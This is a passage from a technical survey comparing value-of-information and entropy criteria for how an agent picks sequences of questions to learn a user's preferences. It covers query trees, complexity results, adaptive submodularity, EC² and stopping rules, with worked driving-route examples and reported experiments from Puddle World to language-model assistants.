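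The solution is a query tree in which every path ends in a policy. Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, call such a tree a conditional plan. Their example is a temperature sensor whose morning reading determines whether it takes a second reading at noon or in the evening.

If questions have prices, the agent also has to decide when to stop. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a query, which changes only its belief, or make a final decision, which ends the process. Leaving out Boutilier's discount factor, and writing c(q) for the price of a query, the value of a belief is

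V(ψ) = max { V∗(ψ), max over q of [Σ Pr(q = j) V(ψ | q = j) − c(q)] }

Solving either recursion exactly is rarely practical. In the driving task, with 16 candidate questions and three answers to each, greedy EVOI solves 48 planning problems per question, or 240 for five questions. The recursion for five questions covers 48⁵, or about 255 million, sequences of questions and answers. If the order of the answers doesn't affect the belief, many sequences produce the same belief, but about 2.6 million different beliefs remain.

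Boutilier does most of this work before any user arrives, by training a function that estimates the value of each query under each belief. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, training took about 3.3 hours, and choosing a query afterwards took a few hundredths of a second. But the estimates were rough, and the agent often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

Krause and Guestrin prove that the problem is hard even when the probabilities are easy to calculate. The tractable case is a chain, in which each unknown depends directly only on its neighbours, as hourly temperatures roughly do. The computation needed to find the best conditional plan for a chain grows with about the cube of its length and the square of the budget.

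A Naive Bayes model is only slightly more complicated. It has one hidden variable and several clues that are independent once that variable is known, such as several careless answers about one junction. Even calculating the decision value of a given set of clues is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Approximating that value to within any fixed factor is also intractable unless P = NP. Finding the best conditional plan is PP-hard for Naive Bayes models. For polytrees, which are networks with no loops, it is NP^PP-hard, and computer scientists believe NP^PP is much harder than NP.

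These results are for the worst case and concern error relative to the true value. An agent can often tolerate a small absolute error, which sampling can achieve. Still, the results imply that no fast method can find the best query tree for every problem, unless widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong.

### Independent junctions

Some problems do not need a query tree. In the original two-junction example, an answer about J changes only what the agent does at J, so a question about K is worth 0.5 whether or not the agent has already asked about J. The two questions together are worth 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. With any number of independent junctions and n questions, the best plan is to ask about the n junctions with the highest EVOI, and greedy EVOI chooses those junctions.

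An agent that reduces policy uncertainty asks about K first, but after two questions it has gained the same 2.3. The order matters when there are more junctions than questions. If 15 rarely visited junctions replace K, as in the example used against the hybrid method, this agent asks about all 15 before J. After 15 questions it has gained 0.5, whereas greedy EVOI gains 1.8 from its first question.

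The values add up because the preferences are independent, one truthful answer settles each junction, and no answer changes where the agent goes.

### Facts that are useful only together

Suppose the user has never seen junction J and cannot say which way to turn there. The left road is sunny in the morning and shaded in the afternoon, and the right road is the opposite. The agent can ask "Will you travel in the morning?" and "Do you want sun?", and it considers "yes" and "no" equally likely for each. The user should turn left if the two answers match and right if they differ.

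The agent is now 50% sure about J. Either of these answers alone would leave it 50% sure, so each question alone is worth nothing. Both answers together raise the value at J from 5 to 10, and that gain of 5 is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the start. A question about K is still worth 0.5.

With two questions to ask, the agent should ask about the time of day and the sun. If it chooses greedily by EVOI, it asks about K first, because that question has an EVOI of 0.5 and each of the other two has an EVOI of zero when asked first. Its second question then adds nothing, so it gains a ninth of what it could have gained.

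Choosing by policy uncertainty leads to the same mistake. An answer about K removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the optimal policy, and an answer to either of the other questions removes none. The entropy of the model does reflect partial progress. It starts at 3 bits, and each of the three questions removes one. An agent that breaks this tie at random asks the two useful questions a third of the time and gains 1.83 on average, but it does better than greedy EVOI by luck. If the toll gate were still on the road, the agent would ask about the toll first, because the toll has 2 bits of entropy.

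Boutilier gives an example in which an agent using greedy EVOI asks no questions. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes in a ring of six, and the agent does not know which two. A liked outcome is worth about 0.95 and a disliked one about 0.05. Six of the agent's decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a seventh is a safe choice worth 0.75. If the agent learns that the user likes a particular outcome, the best risky decision is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, so it still takes the safe choice. No single truthful answer changes the decision, so EVOI is zero for every question. Two well-chosen questions raise the expected value to 0.85, which still exceeds 0.75 after subtracting Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question.

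### Answers too weak to change the decision alone

Questions about the same thing can also depend on each other. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the user prefers left at J, and the user answers questions about J correctly 80% of the time. If the answer is "right", the agent's belief in left falls to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The agent turns left after either answer, so the question's EVOI is zero, although its information gain is about 0.105 bits.

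Now suppose the agent asks two differently worded questions and the user's errors are independent. Two "right" answers have probability 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 together with a preference for right, and 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 together with a preference for left. The agent should now turn right, and the two answers are worth 9 × (0.064 − 0.036) = 0.252. The same calculation gives the value of larger numbers of answers:

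| Answers about J | Value of all of them | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 0.396 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0.609 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.674 | 0.065 |

The marginal returns rise before they fall, so the value of information is not concave in the amount of information. Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value, and Frazier and Powell analysed this non-concavity in 2010 for repeated noisy measurements.

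*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* gives a case with continuous values. The agent must choose between a familiar item with a utility of 0.5 and an unfamiliar one that will probably be worth less. Measurements of the unfamiliar item are very noisy. One measurement isn't worth taking on its own, but the marginal value rises until the third. The researchers had the same problem when they tuned industrial imaging machines, where the greedy method almost never measured highly uncertain options, even those likely to prove best after enough measurements.

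The agent at J gains even more from planning if it can let its second question depend on the first answer. Suppose it has two free questions and the user is truthful about K. Greedy EVOI asks about K and gains 0.5, and one answer about J then adds nothing. The best query tree starts with J:

- If the user answers "left" (probability 0.74), the agent asks about K, which is worth 0.5.
- If the user answers "right" (probability 0.26), it asks about J again, which is now worth 0.97.

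The tree is worth 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.97 = 0.62, while no fixed pair of questions is worth more than 0.5. The best first question has an EVOI of zero, but it is useful because the agent can use the answer to choose the next question.

This result assumes that the errors in the user's answers are independent. Suppose the user sometimes repeats the first answer to J without thinking again. If this happens more than about 22% of the time, two "right" answers are no longer enough to overturn the agent's initial belief, and the second answer is worth nothing. An agent that plans several questions ahead therefore depends more on its model of the user than one that plans for a single answer.

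### Returns that diminish after every answer

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a condition under which a greedy agent cannot do very badly. Let f be a score that the agent wants to raise, such as its expected value or the information it has gained. Let Δ(q | h) be the expected rise in f from asking q when the agent has already heard the answers h. The score is adaptive submodular if

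Δ(q | h) ≥ Δ(q | h′)

whenever h′ contains all the answers in h and possibly more. In other words, no question ever becomes more useful because of an earlier answer. The score is adaptive monotone if Δ(q | h) is never negative.

If a score has both properties, an agent that always asks the question with the highest Δ achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected score of the best query tree with the same number of questions. If the agent asks ℓ questions and the best tree asks k, the agent achieves at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the tree's expected score, so asking twice as many questions guarantees about 86%. An agent that always asks a question with at least half the highest Δ still achieves at least 39% with the same number of questions as the best tree.

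Expected value is adaptive monotone, because EVOI is never negative, but it is adaptive submodular only in easy cases such as independent junctions. In other cases, a question can become more valuable after another is answered. In the example with sun and shade, learning the time of day raises the value of asking about sun from 0 to 4.5, and raises the information the answer gives about the optimal policy from 0 to 1 bit. In the example with the careless user, the value of a second question about J rises from 0 to 0.97 after the answer "right".

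The entropy of the model also fails the test when users make mistakes. The information gain from a question about J starts at 0.105 bits and rises to 0.239 bits after the answer "right", because that answer makes the agent less sure. The average gain over both possible answers falls to 0.085 bits, but the definition requires that the gain not increase after any answer.

Without adaptive submodularity, neither greedy choice nor any other fast method has a general guarantee. Golovin and Krause prove, under standard complexity assumptions, that the gap between what a fast algorithm can guarantee and the best possible result can grow almost in proportion to the number of available questions.

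When answers are truthful, the total prior probability of the models they rule out is a useful score that does have the property. This score is the original form of volume removed. For yes-or-no questions, the most even split maximises both this score and information gain, so a greedy agent chooses the same question under either.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives the resulting guarantee for an agent that keeps asking until it has identified the true model. The agent's expected cost is at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any model. For the original two junctions, p_min is 0.1, so the factor is 3.3. Guaranteeing a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of models is NP-hard.

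### Finding the decision without finding the model

An agent may not need to know which model is true to act well. In an example based on one by Golovin and colleagues, an agent must take a traveller to one of 100 equally likely addresses. The first 99 are reached by one road and the last by another. The agent can ask "Is it this address?" about any of them. Every such question rules out the same expected amount of probability, so an agent trying to identify the address may go down the list and need about 50 questions. Asking about the last address first would tell it which road to take after one question.

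Measuring the entropy of the decision instead of the address solves this case but not others. Suppose the right way at J is written on a note behind one of 1,024 doors, and the agent knows nothing else about J. Ten yes-or-no questions would reveal the number of the door. None of them gives information about the right way, while opening a door at random has a small chance of revealing the note. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore opens about 512 doors on average, whether it chooses queries by policy uncertainty or by EVOI. The best plan is to ask the ten questions and open one door.

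Golovin and colleagues prove that such failures can be large. Greedy EVOI and greedy information gain about the decision can each have an expected cost at least on the order of n/log n times the optimum, where n measures the size of the problem.

Their replacement, called EC² (for equivalence class edge cutting), groups the models that lead to the same decision. It draws an edge between every two models in different groups, weighted by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two models. The agent asks the question expected to cut the most weight and stops when no edge is left.

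In the example with sun and shade, the decision at J depends on four equally likely combinations of facts. Two favour left and two favour right, so four edges connect combinations that favour different directions. Learning the time of day cuts three of these edges, although the agent is still only 50% sure which way to go at J. Learning whether the user wants sun then cuts the last one. The weight of the edges cut is adaptive submodular, so the agent gets credit for progress that neither EVOI nor policy uncertainty measures.

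That credit does not make the agent choose well when it has only two questions. If the policy must be right at both J and K, there are 24 edges. A question about K cuts 20 of them and either of the other two questions cuts 18, so EC² also starts with K. This does not harm an agent that will keep asking until it knows the whole policy, because it needs all three answers anyway. But an agent with only two questions gains 0.5 instead of 4.5. EC² is designed to reach a decision with few questions, and its edges do not account for reach or stakes.

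Careless answers never rule out a preference for certain, so edges between preferences would not be fully cut even after every question, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes. Golovin and colleagues instead list every pattern of answers the user could give to all the available questions, then group the patterns by the decision the agent would make after seeing the whole pattern.

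Suppose there are three questions about J, the agent starts 90% sure of left, and the user answers correctly 80% of the time. The agent would turn right only after three "right" answers, so it can stop at the first "left" and asks 1.36 questions on average. It gains 0.396, the same as if it always asked all three. The first question has zero EVOI, so an agent that chooses queries greedily by EVOI gains nothing.

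The guarantees differ in what they promise:

| Greedy criterion | Goal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Any score that is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular | Highest score from a fixed number of questions | At least 63% of the best possible expected score |
| Information gain about the model, truthful yes-or-no answers | Identify the model | Expected cost at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest |
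| EC² | Reach the decision that all the answers together would support | Expected cost at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest |
| EVOI, or information gain about the decision | Reach that decision | None; the cost can be on the order of n/log n times the lowest |

For careless users, p_min in the EC² bound is the smallest probability of any combination of a preference and a pattern of errors. In the case with three questions it is 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.0008, so the factor is about 15, which gives no useful guarantee for an agent that can ask only three questions. The bound may also be too favourable, because Golovin and colleagues derived it from an early version of a theorem in *Adaptive Submodularity*, and the later version of that article gives a squared logarithm for problems of this kind.

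The number of answer patterns doubles with every additional yes-or-no question, so Golovin and colleagues also offer a faster approximation. It selects the question that most reduces 1 − Σp², where each p is the probability of a hypothesis. In their simulations, it identified the right theory of human choice more often than information gain or EVOI when the theories had fixed parameters, but not when the parameters were uncertain. However, if the hypotheses are the user's preferred directions, a single fact about the time or the sun leaves every p unchanged, so the approximation assigns it no value.

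EC² also assumes that each model belongs to exactly one decision, but often several decisions are good enough. If K has the third road from the earlier example, worth 9.9 under either preference, and the designer accepts any loss of up to 0.1, the agent does not need to ask about K. EC² would still separate the two preferences, because each has a different best road. In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) allow the groups, which they call decision regions, to overlap. Their algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting, tries to bring all the remaining models inside a single region as quickly as possible. They prove that it is competitive with the optimal policy, and they apply it to a robot arm that must locate an object by touch.

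### Looking a few questions ahead

Another way to repair greedy EVOI is to apply its measure of value to sets of questions. Heckerman and colleagues do this for a system that diagnoses patients and can order tests. If some test is worth more than its price, the system orders the best one, as greedy EVOI would. If none is, it ranks the tests by net value and evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than its total price, the system orders the top-ranked test and starts again with the result. With n tests it evaluates n sets instead of all 2ⁿ.

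Evaluating one large set can still be slow, because m yes-or-no results have 2ᵐ combinations. Heckerman and colleagues give each result a weight equal to the logarithm of how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The weights of independent results add up, and the sum of many weights is roughly normal, so its mean and variance are enough to estimate how often the evidence will cross the threshold for changing the decision.

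For the careless user at J, each answer has a weight of ln 4 for or against turning right, and the agent turns right only if the total exceeds ln 9. The approximation gives a value of 0.27 for two answers and 0.73 for six, compared with exact values of 0.252 and 0.674. It is practical for Naive Bayes models, where exact computation is hard, if a small absolute error is acceptable. It would fail for the facts about time and sun, because each has a weight of zero and they are valuable only in combination.

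*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* describes a wider family of methods. The agent considers every batch of measurements that satisfies some constraint, finds the batch with the highest net value, takes one measurement from it, and then repeats the calculation. If a batch may contain only one measurement, this is greedy EVOI. The paper recommends a "blinkered" estimate, in which all the measurements in a batch concern the same item:

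value of an item = max over k of (value of k measurements of it − their total price)

The extra work is at most proportional to the number of measurements the agent can make, if a few statistics can summarise the results.

If the agent treats each junction as an item, the blinkered estimate finds that the two facts about J are worth 4.5 together and asks for one of them first. If it treats each fact as a separate item, it misses them. The gains from two free questions in the three versions of the example are:

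| Method | Independent junctions | Sun and shade | Careless about J, truthful about K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy EVOI | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Greedy policy uncertainty | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Growing sets of tests | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blinkered, one batch per junction | 2.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact recursion | 2.3 | 4.5 | 0.62 |

Growing sets do not help with sun and shade because the method considers questions in combination only when no single question has positive net value. The question about K does, so the method asks it first and has only one question left when it considers the two facts together. The blinkered estimate misses the best tree in the last column because it compares two questions about J, worth 0.252, with one about K. It cannot represent a plan that asks about J first and then about K if the answer is "left".

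When measurements are free and measurements of different items do not reinforce each other, the blinkered method is guaranteed to obtain at least 1/n of the value of the best plan, where n is the number of items. For two junctions that is at least half, and in the last column the method obtains about 80%.

Some problems do not require this much foresight. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which one-step analysis did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. They also cite a proof by Kalagnanam and Henrion that one-step choice is optimal when utility is linear and the hypothesis determines the evidence exactly. Neither difficult case at J meets the second condition, because the preferred direction does not determine the time of day and the careless user's preference does not determine the answer.

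### When to stop asking

If each question has a price, the exact rule is that the agent should stop asking when no question has a positive net value, counting everything it might ask later. Tuisov derives this rule from the recursion. If the agent uses one-step EVOI instead of the full value, it stops too early whenever the first of several useful questions is worthless by itself.

The careless user at J shows how much the stopping rule matters. Suppose the agent can ask up to three questions, all about J. Greedy EVOI asks none at any price above zero. The blinkered estimate compares the expected gain of 0.396 with the price of all three questions, so it stops if each costs more than 0.13. The best query tree stops at the first "left" and asks only 1.36 questions on average, so it is worth starting at any price up to 0.29. At a price of 0.15, the blinkered agent asks nothing and misses a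 net gain of 0.19.

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* gives an upper bound on this loss when only one item is uncertain. After the blinkered method stops, the best plan can gain at most the total cost of the remaining measurements, which here is 3 × 0.15 = 0.45.

An agent that uses entropy needs a different kind of threshold, because information gain and price are in different units. Suppose the agent asks whenever the gain is above 0.1 bits. At J the first question gives 0.105 bits, so the agent asks it. It stops after "left", where the next question would give only 0.03 bits, and continues after "right", where the next question would give 0.24 bits. This is close to the best tree, and at a price of 0.15 the agent earns a net 0.17. But a threshold of 0.11 bits would prevent the first question. And with a threshold of 0.1 bits, the agent would ask just as many questions if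 the loss from a wrong turn were a hundredth as large. Choosing the threshold well requires knowing what a bit is worth in this decision, which EVOI calculates.

The stopping rule in EC² has a related weakness. The agent keeps asking questions as long as any further answer could change its decision, even if the change would bring almost no reward.

A common shortcut for agents with a fixed budget is to ask the question with the highest ratio of value to price, but Tuisov notes that this is not optimal in general. Suppose the agent can spend 1.55, and the prices are still 1.5 for J and 0.1 for K. K offers five units of value per unit of price and J only 1.2, so the agent asks about K. That leaves 1.45, which is too little for J, so the agent gains 0.5 instead of the 1.8 it would have gained from J.

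In many cases, two simple calculations show whether the agent should keep asking, without a query tree. If any question's one-step EVOI exceeds its price, the agent should not stop yet, because asking that question alone would yield an expected gain. If every question's price exceeds the value of perfect information, the agent should stop, just as it should when only one question is allowed. For the careless user at J, one-step EVOI is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.9, so at any price between 0 and 0.9 the agent has to look ahead to know whether to ask.

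## Sequences of questions in experiments

An agent that looks one question ahead can fail badly on problems designed to defeat it, and experiments show how it does on more ordinary problems. Few of these experiments compare a value criterion with an entropy criterion over several questions. Cohn and colleagues (2011) made the most direct comparison, between Expected Myopic Gain (EMG) and Active Sampling (AS).

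### Puddle World

The experiment used Puddle World, a 21 × 21 grid. The agent always starts on the same square and moves one square at a time in any of four directions. Its moves always succeed, and the task never ends. Two spots on the grid give reward. Each is either a goal, worth about +1 per step at its centre, or a puddle, worth about −1, and the effect fades with distance. Each spot has 25 possible positions, so there are 25 × 25 × 4 = 2,500 reward functions, all equally likely at the start.

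In each trial, the experimenters drew one of 2,500 reward functions at random as the user's true reward function. The agent asked up to five action queries, and a simulated user answered each with the best action under that function. Five queries with four possible answers each allow only 1,024 sequences of answers, too few to distinguish all 2,500 functions, so the agent had to be selective about what it asked.

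Cohn and colleagues ran the test at four discount factors:

| Discount factor | What a reward 20 moves away still counts for | Which method had the lower policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost nothing | EMG throughout, with AS no better than random |
| 0.9 | 12% | EMG for queries 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | 82% | AS for queries 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | 98% | EMG |

With γ = 0.2, only rewards close to the start matter. EMG selects questions about the squares there, while AS does not account for distance. EMG's lead was clear but tiny in absolute terms. The average policy loss was below 0.0007 even before the first question, so with a penalty of 0.001 per question, the agent should not have asked anything.

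Cohn and colleagues expected EMG's advantage to keep shrinking as γ approached 1, but it returned at 0.999, so they examined the queries to find out why. An agent that has settled on a goal collects a reward of about 1 per step, which adds up to about 100 when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 when γ = 0.999. Five steps through the middle of a puddle on the way there reduce the total by about 5, which is 5% when γ = 0.99 but only 0.5% when γ = 0.999. At 0.999, EMG therefore concentrated its queries around the goal, to find the best place to settle, while AS favored neither the goal nor the puddle.

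At 0.99, both the route and the destination matter. Cohn and colleagues suggest that AS can do better than EMG here because both methods choose one question at a time, and the questions AS chooses may happen to form a better combination. This explanation fits the result, but they did not test it. Testing a version of EMG that plans two questions ahead would have shown whether choosing one at a time was the cause.

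The experiment also tested only one entropy rule, AS, which scores each state separately, although in Puddle World an answer about one square can reveal the best move on many others. An agent that chose queries by information gain about the whole policy would have accounted for these links and might have done better than AS. In the driving task, where sequences ran to seven queries, EMG again outperformed AS when given enough time to evaluate four candidates per query.

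### Two questions in a row

A year earlier, Cohn and colleagues had tested how much EMG loses by looking only one question ahead. They used the small tree and grid in which the agent asks directly about transitions or rewards. In each of 10,000 trials, the agent asked EMG's question, updated its belief and used EMG again to choose another. They also computed the value of every fixed pair of questions and took the pair with the highest average.

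| Query and domain | EMG twice | Best fixed pair | Two random questions | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, tree | 0.0386 | 0.0379 | 0.0254 | 0.0592 |
| Transition, grid | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.640 | 3.98 |
| Reward, tree | 0.0960 | 0.0968 | 0.0907 | 0.134 |
| Reward, grid | 2.31 | 2.13 | 1.60 | 4.42 |

In the grid, EMG did 8% better than the best fixed pair for reward queries and 6% worse for transition queries. In the tree, EMG and the best fixed pair were within 2% of each other.

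A one-step rule such as EMG can beat the best fixed pair of questions because its second question can depend on the first answer. Suppose an agent starts at a junction where it is 50% sure of the user's preference, and the right choice is worth 10. Each road leads to one more junction, where the agent is again 50% sure and the right choice is worth 4. A question about the starting junction is worth 5, and a question about a later junction is worth 2 if the agent reaches it. With EMG, the agent asks about the starting junction, then about the junction on the road it will now take, and gains 5 + 2 = 7. With a fixed pair, the agent must choose the later junction before hearing the first answer. Half the time it takes the other road, so it gains only 5 + 1 = 6 on average.

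The fixed pair has an advantage of its own, because the search over all pairs can find two questions that are valuable only together. The best query tree would combine both advantages, but Cohn did not compute it. His thesis explains that the answer to a transition query is a set of probabilities that can vary continuously, so a plan would need a follow-up question for each of infinitely many answers. EMG reached between 29% and 72% of the upper limit given by the omniscient benchmark, which leaves a lot of room for a better plan.

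The second EMG question added between 64% and 91% as much as the first had in the earlier single-question results. In a longer run of transition queries in the grid, each further question generally added less. If every question carries a penalty, the agent's net gain therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and a larger penalty brings the peak earlier. Diminishing returns on average are not enough to satisfy Golovin and Krause's condition, which must hold after every answer. But they suggest that these two domains contain few questions that are valuable only in combination.

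### Answers the agent did not expect

In the test where random answers unexpectedly followed EMG's question, the extra information made careful choice less important. Subtracting Cohn's averages shows how much more the agent gained by asking EMG's question than by asking a random one:

| Query and domain | No extra answer | One extra answer | Two extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, tree | 0.0065 | 0.0056 | 0.0046 |
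| Transition, grid | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Reward, tree | 0.0046 | 0.0023 | 0.001 |
| Reward, grid | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

In the tree, two extra answers reduced EMG's lead by about 30% for transition queries and almost eliminated it for reward queries. In the grid, the lead fell by only 10 to 20%. This is probably because the tree has only six transition queries and the grid has 32, so a random answer in the tree is more likely to address a question the agent has just asked. Cohn notes that an agent expecting extra information might do better to ask at random and avoid the computation.

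### Asking on the way

An agent that can ask at any point must also choose when to ask. Under the waiting rule that Cohn tested, the agent keeps moving until an answer to the query selected by EMG could change its next action. In the grid, this raised the value of a transition query by about a fifth but had no effect on the value of reward queries.

In the tree, the agent can benefit from waiting to ask. EMG's transition query is about state 2, but the answer does not affect the agent's action in state 0, and half the time the agent ends up in state 1, where the answer is useless. If the agent moves first, it can ask about the state it has reached. In the grid, waiting lets the agent find out which of the two penalty states it has strayed towards.

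The rule checks only the question that EMG ranks highest, so it can miss a question with a lower EVOI that might have changed the next action. Once the agent has moved, it is too late to use that answer. The rule also relies on immediate answers. If the user took one step to reply, an agent that waited until junction J to ask would have to turn before it received the answer.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, plan for such delays by choosing the question together with the agent's behaviour while it waits. For a question q and waiting behaviour π, the value is

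E[rewards collected while waiting] + E[γ^τ V∗(ψ | q = j)] − price of q

where τ is the number of steps until the answer arrives, and V∗ now starts from the state the agent has reached by then. For each question, the agent solves one planning problem to find the best waiting behaviour. It then picks the best combination.

They tested this on an agent that builds a machine from three components, each of which has three possible types. Configuring a component takes two steps, and the agent cannot undo it. Every step before completion reduces the reward by 0.2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At the start, the agent may ask one question without penalty about which type the user would choose for one component, and the answer arrives two steps later. In each of 180 trials, the agent considered ten randomly generated reward functions equally likely.

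The agent that chose its question and its behaviour together achieved the highest average value. It asked about a component it was unsure of and meanwhile configured one it was surer about. An agent that kept to its old plan while waiting did worse, because it sometimes configured a component before a useful answer about it could arrive. It still did better than an agent that asked nothing.

The worst policy was to ask the best question for an idle agent and then do nothing until the answer came. It did worse than not asking at all. Two idle steps add penalties of 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38, and all later rewards are discounted by 19%. The question's EVOI would still be positive, because EVOI leaves out the loss from waiting.

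### Paying to see rewards

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in which the agent acts repeatedly but sees an action's reward only if the agent accepts a penalty. The paper begins with an agent that chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards. One more observation usually does not change which action looks best, so an agent that considers only the value of the next observation stops querying too early.

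Their alternative estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's mind. If that number is m and each observation costs c, the agent pays only when

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current favourite now)

where α is a setting that the designer chooses. Suppose α = 1, observations cost 2, and the agent would need 20 of them to change its mind. It should pay if committing now would lose more than 40 over the remaining rounds, even though the first observation is worth almost nothing by itself. In tests over 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better with different prices.

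Krueger and colleagues then turned to MDPs with several states. They calculated how much the agent would gain per episode from knowing the reward of a given action in a given state, and set the number of paid observations in proportion:

observations = k × episodes remaining × value of information / price

With k = 1 and 4,096 episodes remaining, knowing a reward exactly would be worth about 41 in total if it were worth 0.01 per episode. That would justify about four observations at a penalty of 10 each, but one noisy observation reveals less than the exact reward.

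This rule did well in a Y-shaped problem where the agent passes through a long row of states before choosing between two ends. It did not observe the rewards in the row, which the agent collects whatever it does. Like the toll before the two junctions, they don't affect the choice. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the rule collected more reward than methods that simulated several fixed numbers of observations and chose the best, but it also made more observations and did worse overall once their cost was subtracted. Krueger and colleagues think a smaller k might have helped, and they warn that their results are not a rigorous evaluation. No method in these tests chose observations by entropy, so the tests show weaknesses in value rules but not that entropy would do better.

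### Assistants built on language models

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two criteria. Its assistant, REVOIR, keeps a short list of things the user might mean, written in plain language and weighted by a language model. To evaluate a question, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if that value, minus the user's effort, exceeds the value of acting immediately.

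REVOIR was tested on ambiguous factual questions and on household tasks in which the assistant had to respect the user's preferences. A second language model played the user. In both tasks, REVOIR succeeded more often and asked fewer questions than methods based on information gain, prompting or fine-tuning. In the household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as an assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked.

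REVOIR's lead over information gain could come from better questions or from a better stopping rule. REVOIR uses one calculation to choose a question and to decide whether to ask it, whereas an agent that maximises information gain needs a separate stopping rule. Comparing whole assistants therefore does not show which of the two caused the lead.

REVOIR can also account for information that the assistant will receive without asking. In one version of the factual task, the user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR often answered at once, because a correction would provide the same information as a clarifying question. Assistants that relied on general reasoning did not adapt in this way, and they asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Corrections can also make it better to act first at junction J. Suppose asking there carries a penalty of 1, and a wrong turn that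 the user corrects carries a penalty of 3. The agent's best guess is wrong 20% of the time, so acting first has an average penalty of 0.6, which is lower than the penalty for asking. An agent that ignored corrections would value the question at 2 on arrival and ask it.

*Value of Information* compares a value criterion with a different uncertainty rule, under which the assistant keeps asking questions until its stated confidence in its best action reaches a threshold. The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, and used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The value criterion matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored a utility of 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold, 90% confidence.

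That test suits the value criterion because the stakes vary. Guessing the animal correctly is worth 1, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. At 90% confidence, further questions can add at most 0.1 for the animal but up to 1 for the diagnosis. An assistant that uses a single threshold stops at the same point in both games, whereas one that calculates value will ask more questions about the disease.

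Within one game, however, every correct guess is worth the same, and one-step value can be a poor criterion for choosing questions. Suppose the assistant considers 100 animals equally likely. Any yes-or-no question that separates them into two groups doubles its chance of guessing correctly from 1% to 2%, however uneven the groups are. "Is it a zebra?" therefore has the same EVOI as a question that splits the animals in half, 0.01, but its information gain is 0.08 bits rather than 1 bit. An agent that chooses questions by information gain finds the animal in at most seven questions, while one that asks about one animal at a time needs about 50 on average.

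The one-step rule also stops too early in this example. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, no single question has a positive net value, so the assistant guesses at once, although seven questions would guarantee a correct guess for a total penalty of only 0.07. The assistant in *Value of Information* also looks one step ahead. Its good results may depend partly on the language model, which proposes the small set of targeted questions that the assistant evaluates. If these questions already divide the possibilities well, ties between good and bad questions do less harm.

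### Simulated users and correct priors

Cohn and colleagues left tests with human users to future work, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues still used a language model to play the user. A simulated user does not lose patience as the questions continue. When experimenters penalized each question, they chose the size of the penalty themselves, so the results depend on how well it reflects a person's effort.

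Cohn and colleagues tested sequences most thoroughly in small domains. They describe the tree and grid as toy problems, and Puddle World has only 441 possible action queries. In a larger problem, the agent has to narrow the possible queries to a shorter list, and even a good criterion cannot select a good query if the list does not include one.

In the tree, the grid and Puddle World, the true model also came from the agent's own prior, and the simulated user answered correctly. Errors matter more in a sequence because they accumulate. Suppose an agent treats every answer as certain, but the user names the wrong action 5% of the time. The chance that the agent still considers the true reward function possible is 95% after one answer and 77% after five. Once the agent has ruled out the true reward function, the questions it chooses under either criterion distinguish only between wrong ones.

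The later studies relax this condition in part. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a model of the user that differed from the simulator. Krueger and colleagues gave their agent a prior that was too optimistic about rewards. In the chain, an agent that never chose to see a reward did remarkably well when the penalty for seeing one was high, which they attribute partly to the optimistic prior. Cohn and colleagues did not test a Puddle World agent that began with a list omitting the true reward function, or with too much trust in a careless user, so the lead that EMG or AS had at each discount factor was shown only for an agent whose prior and user model are right.
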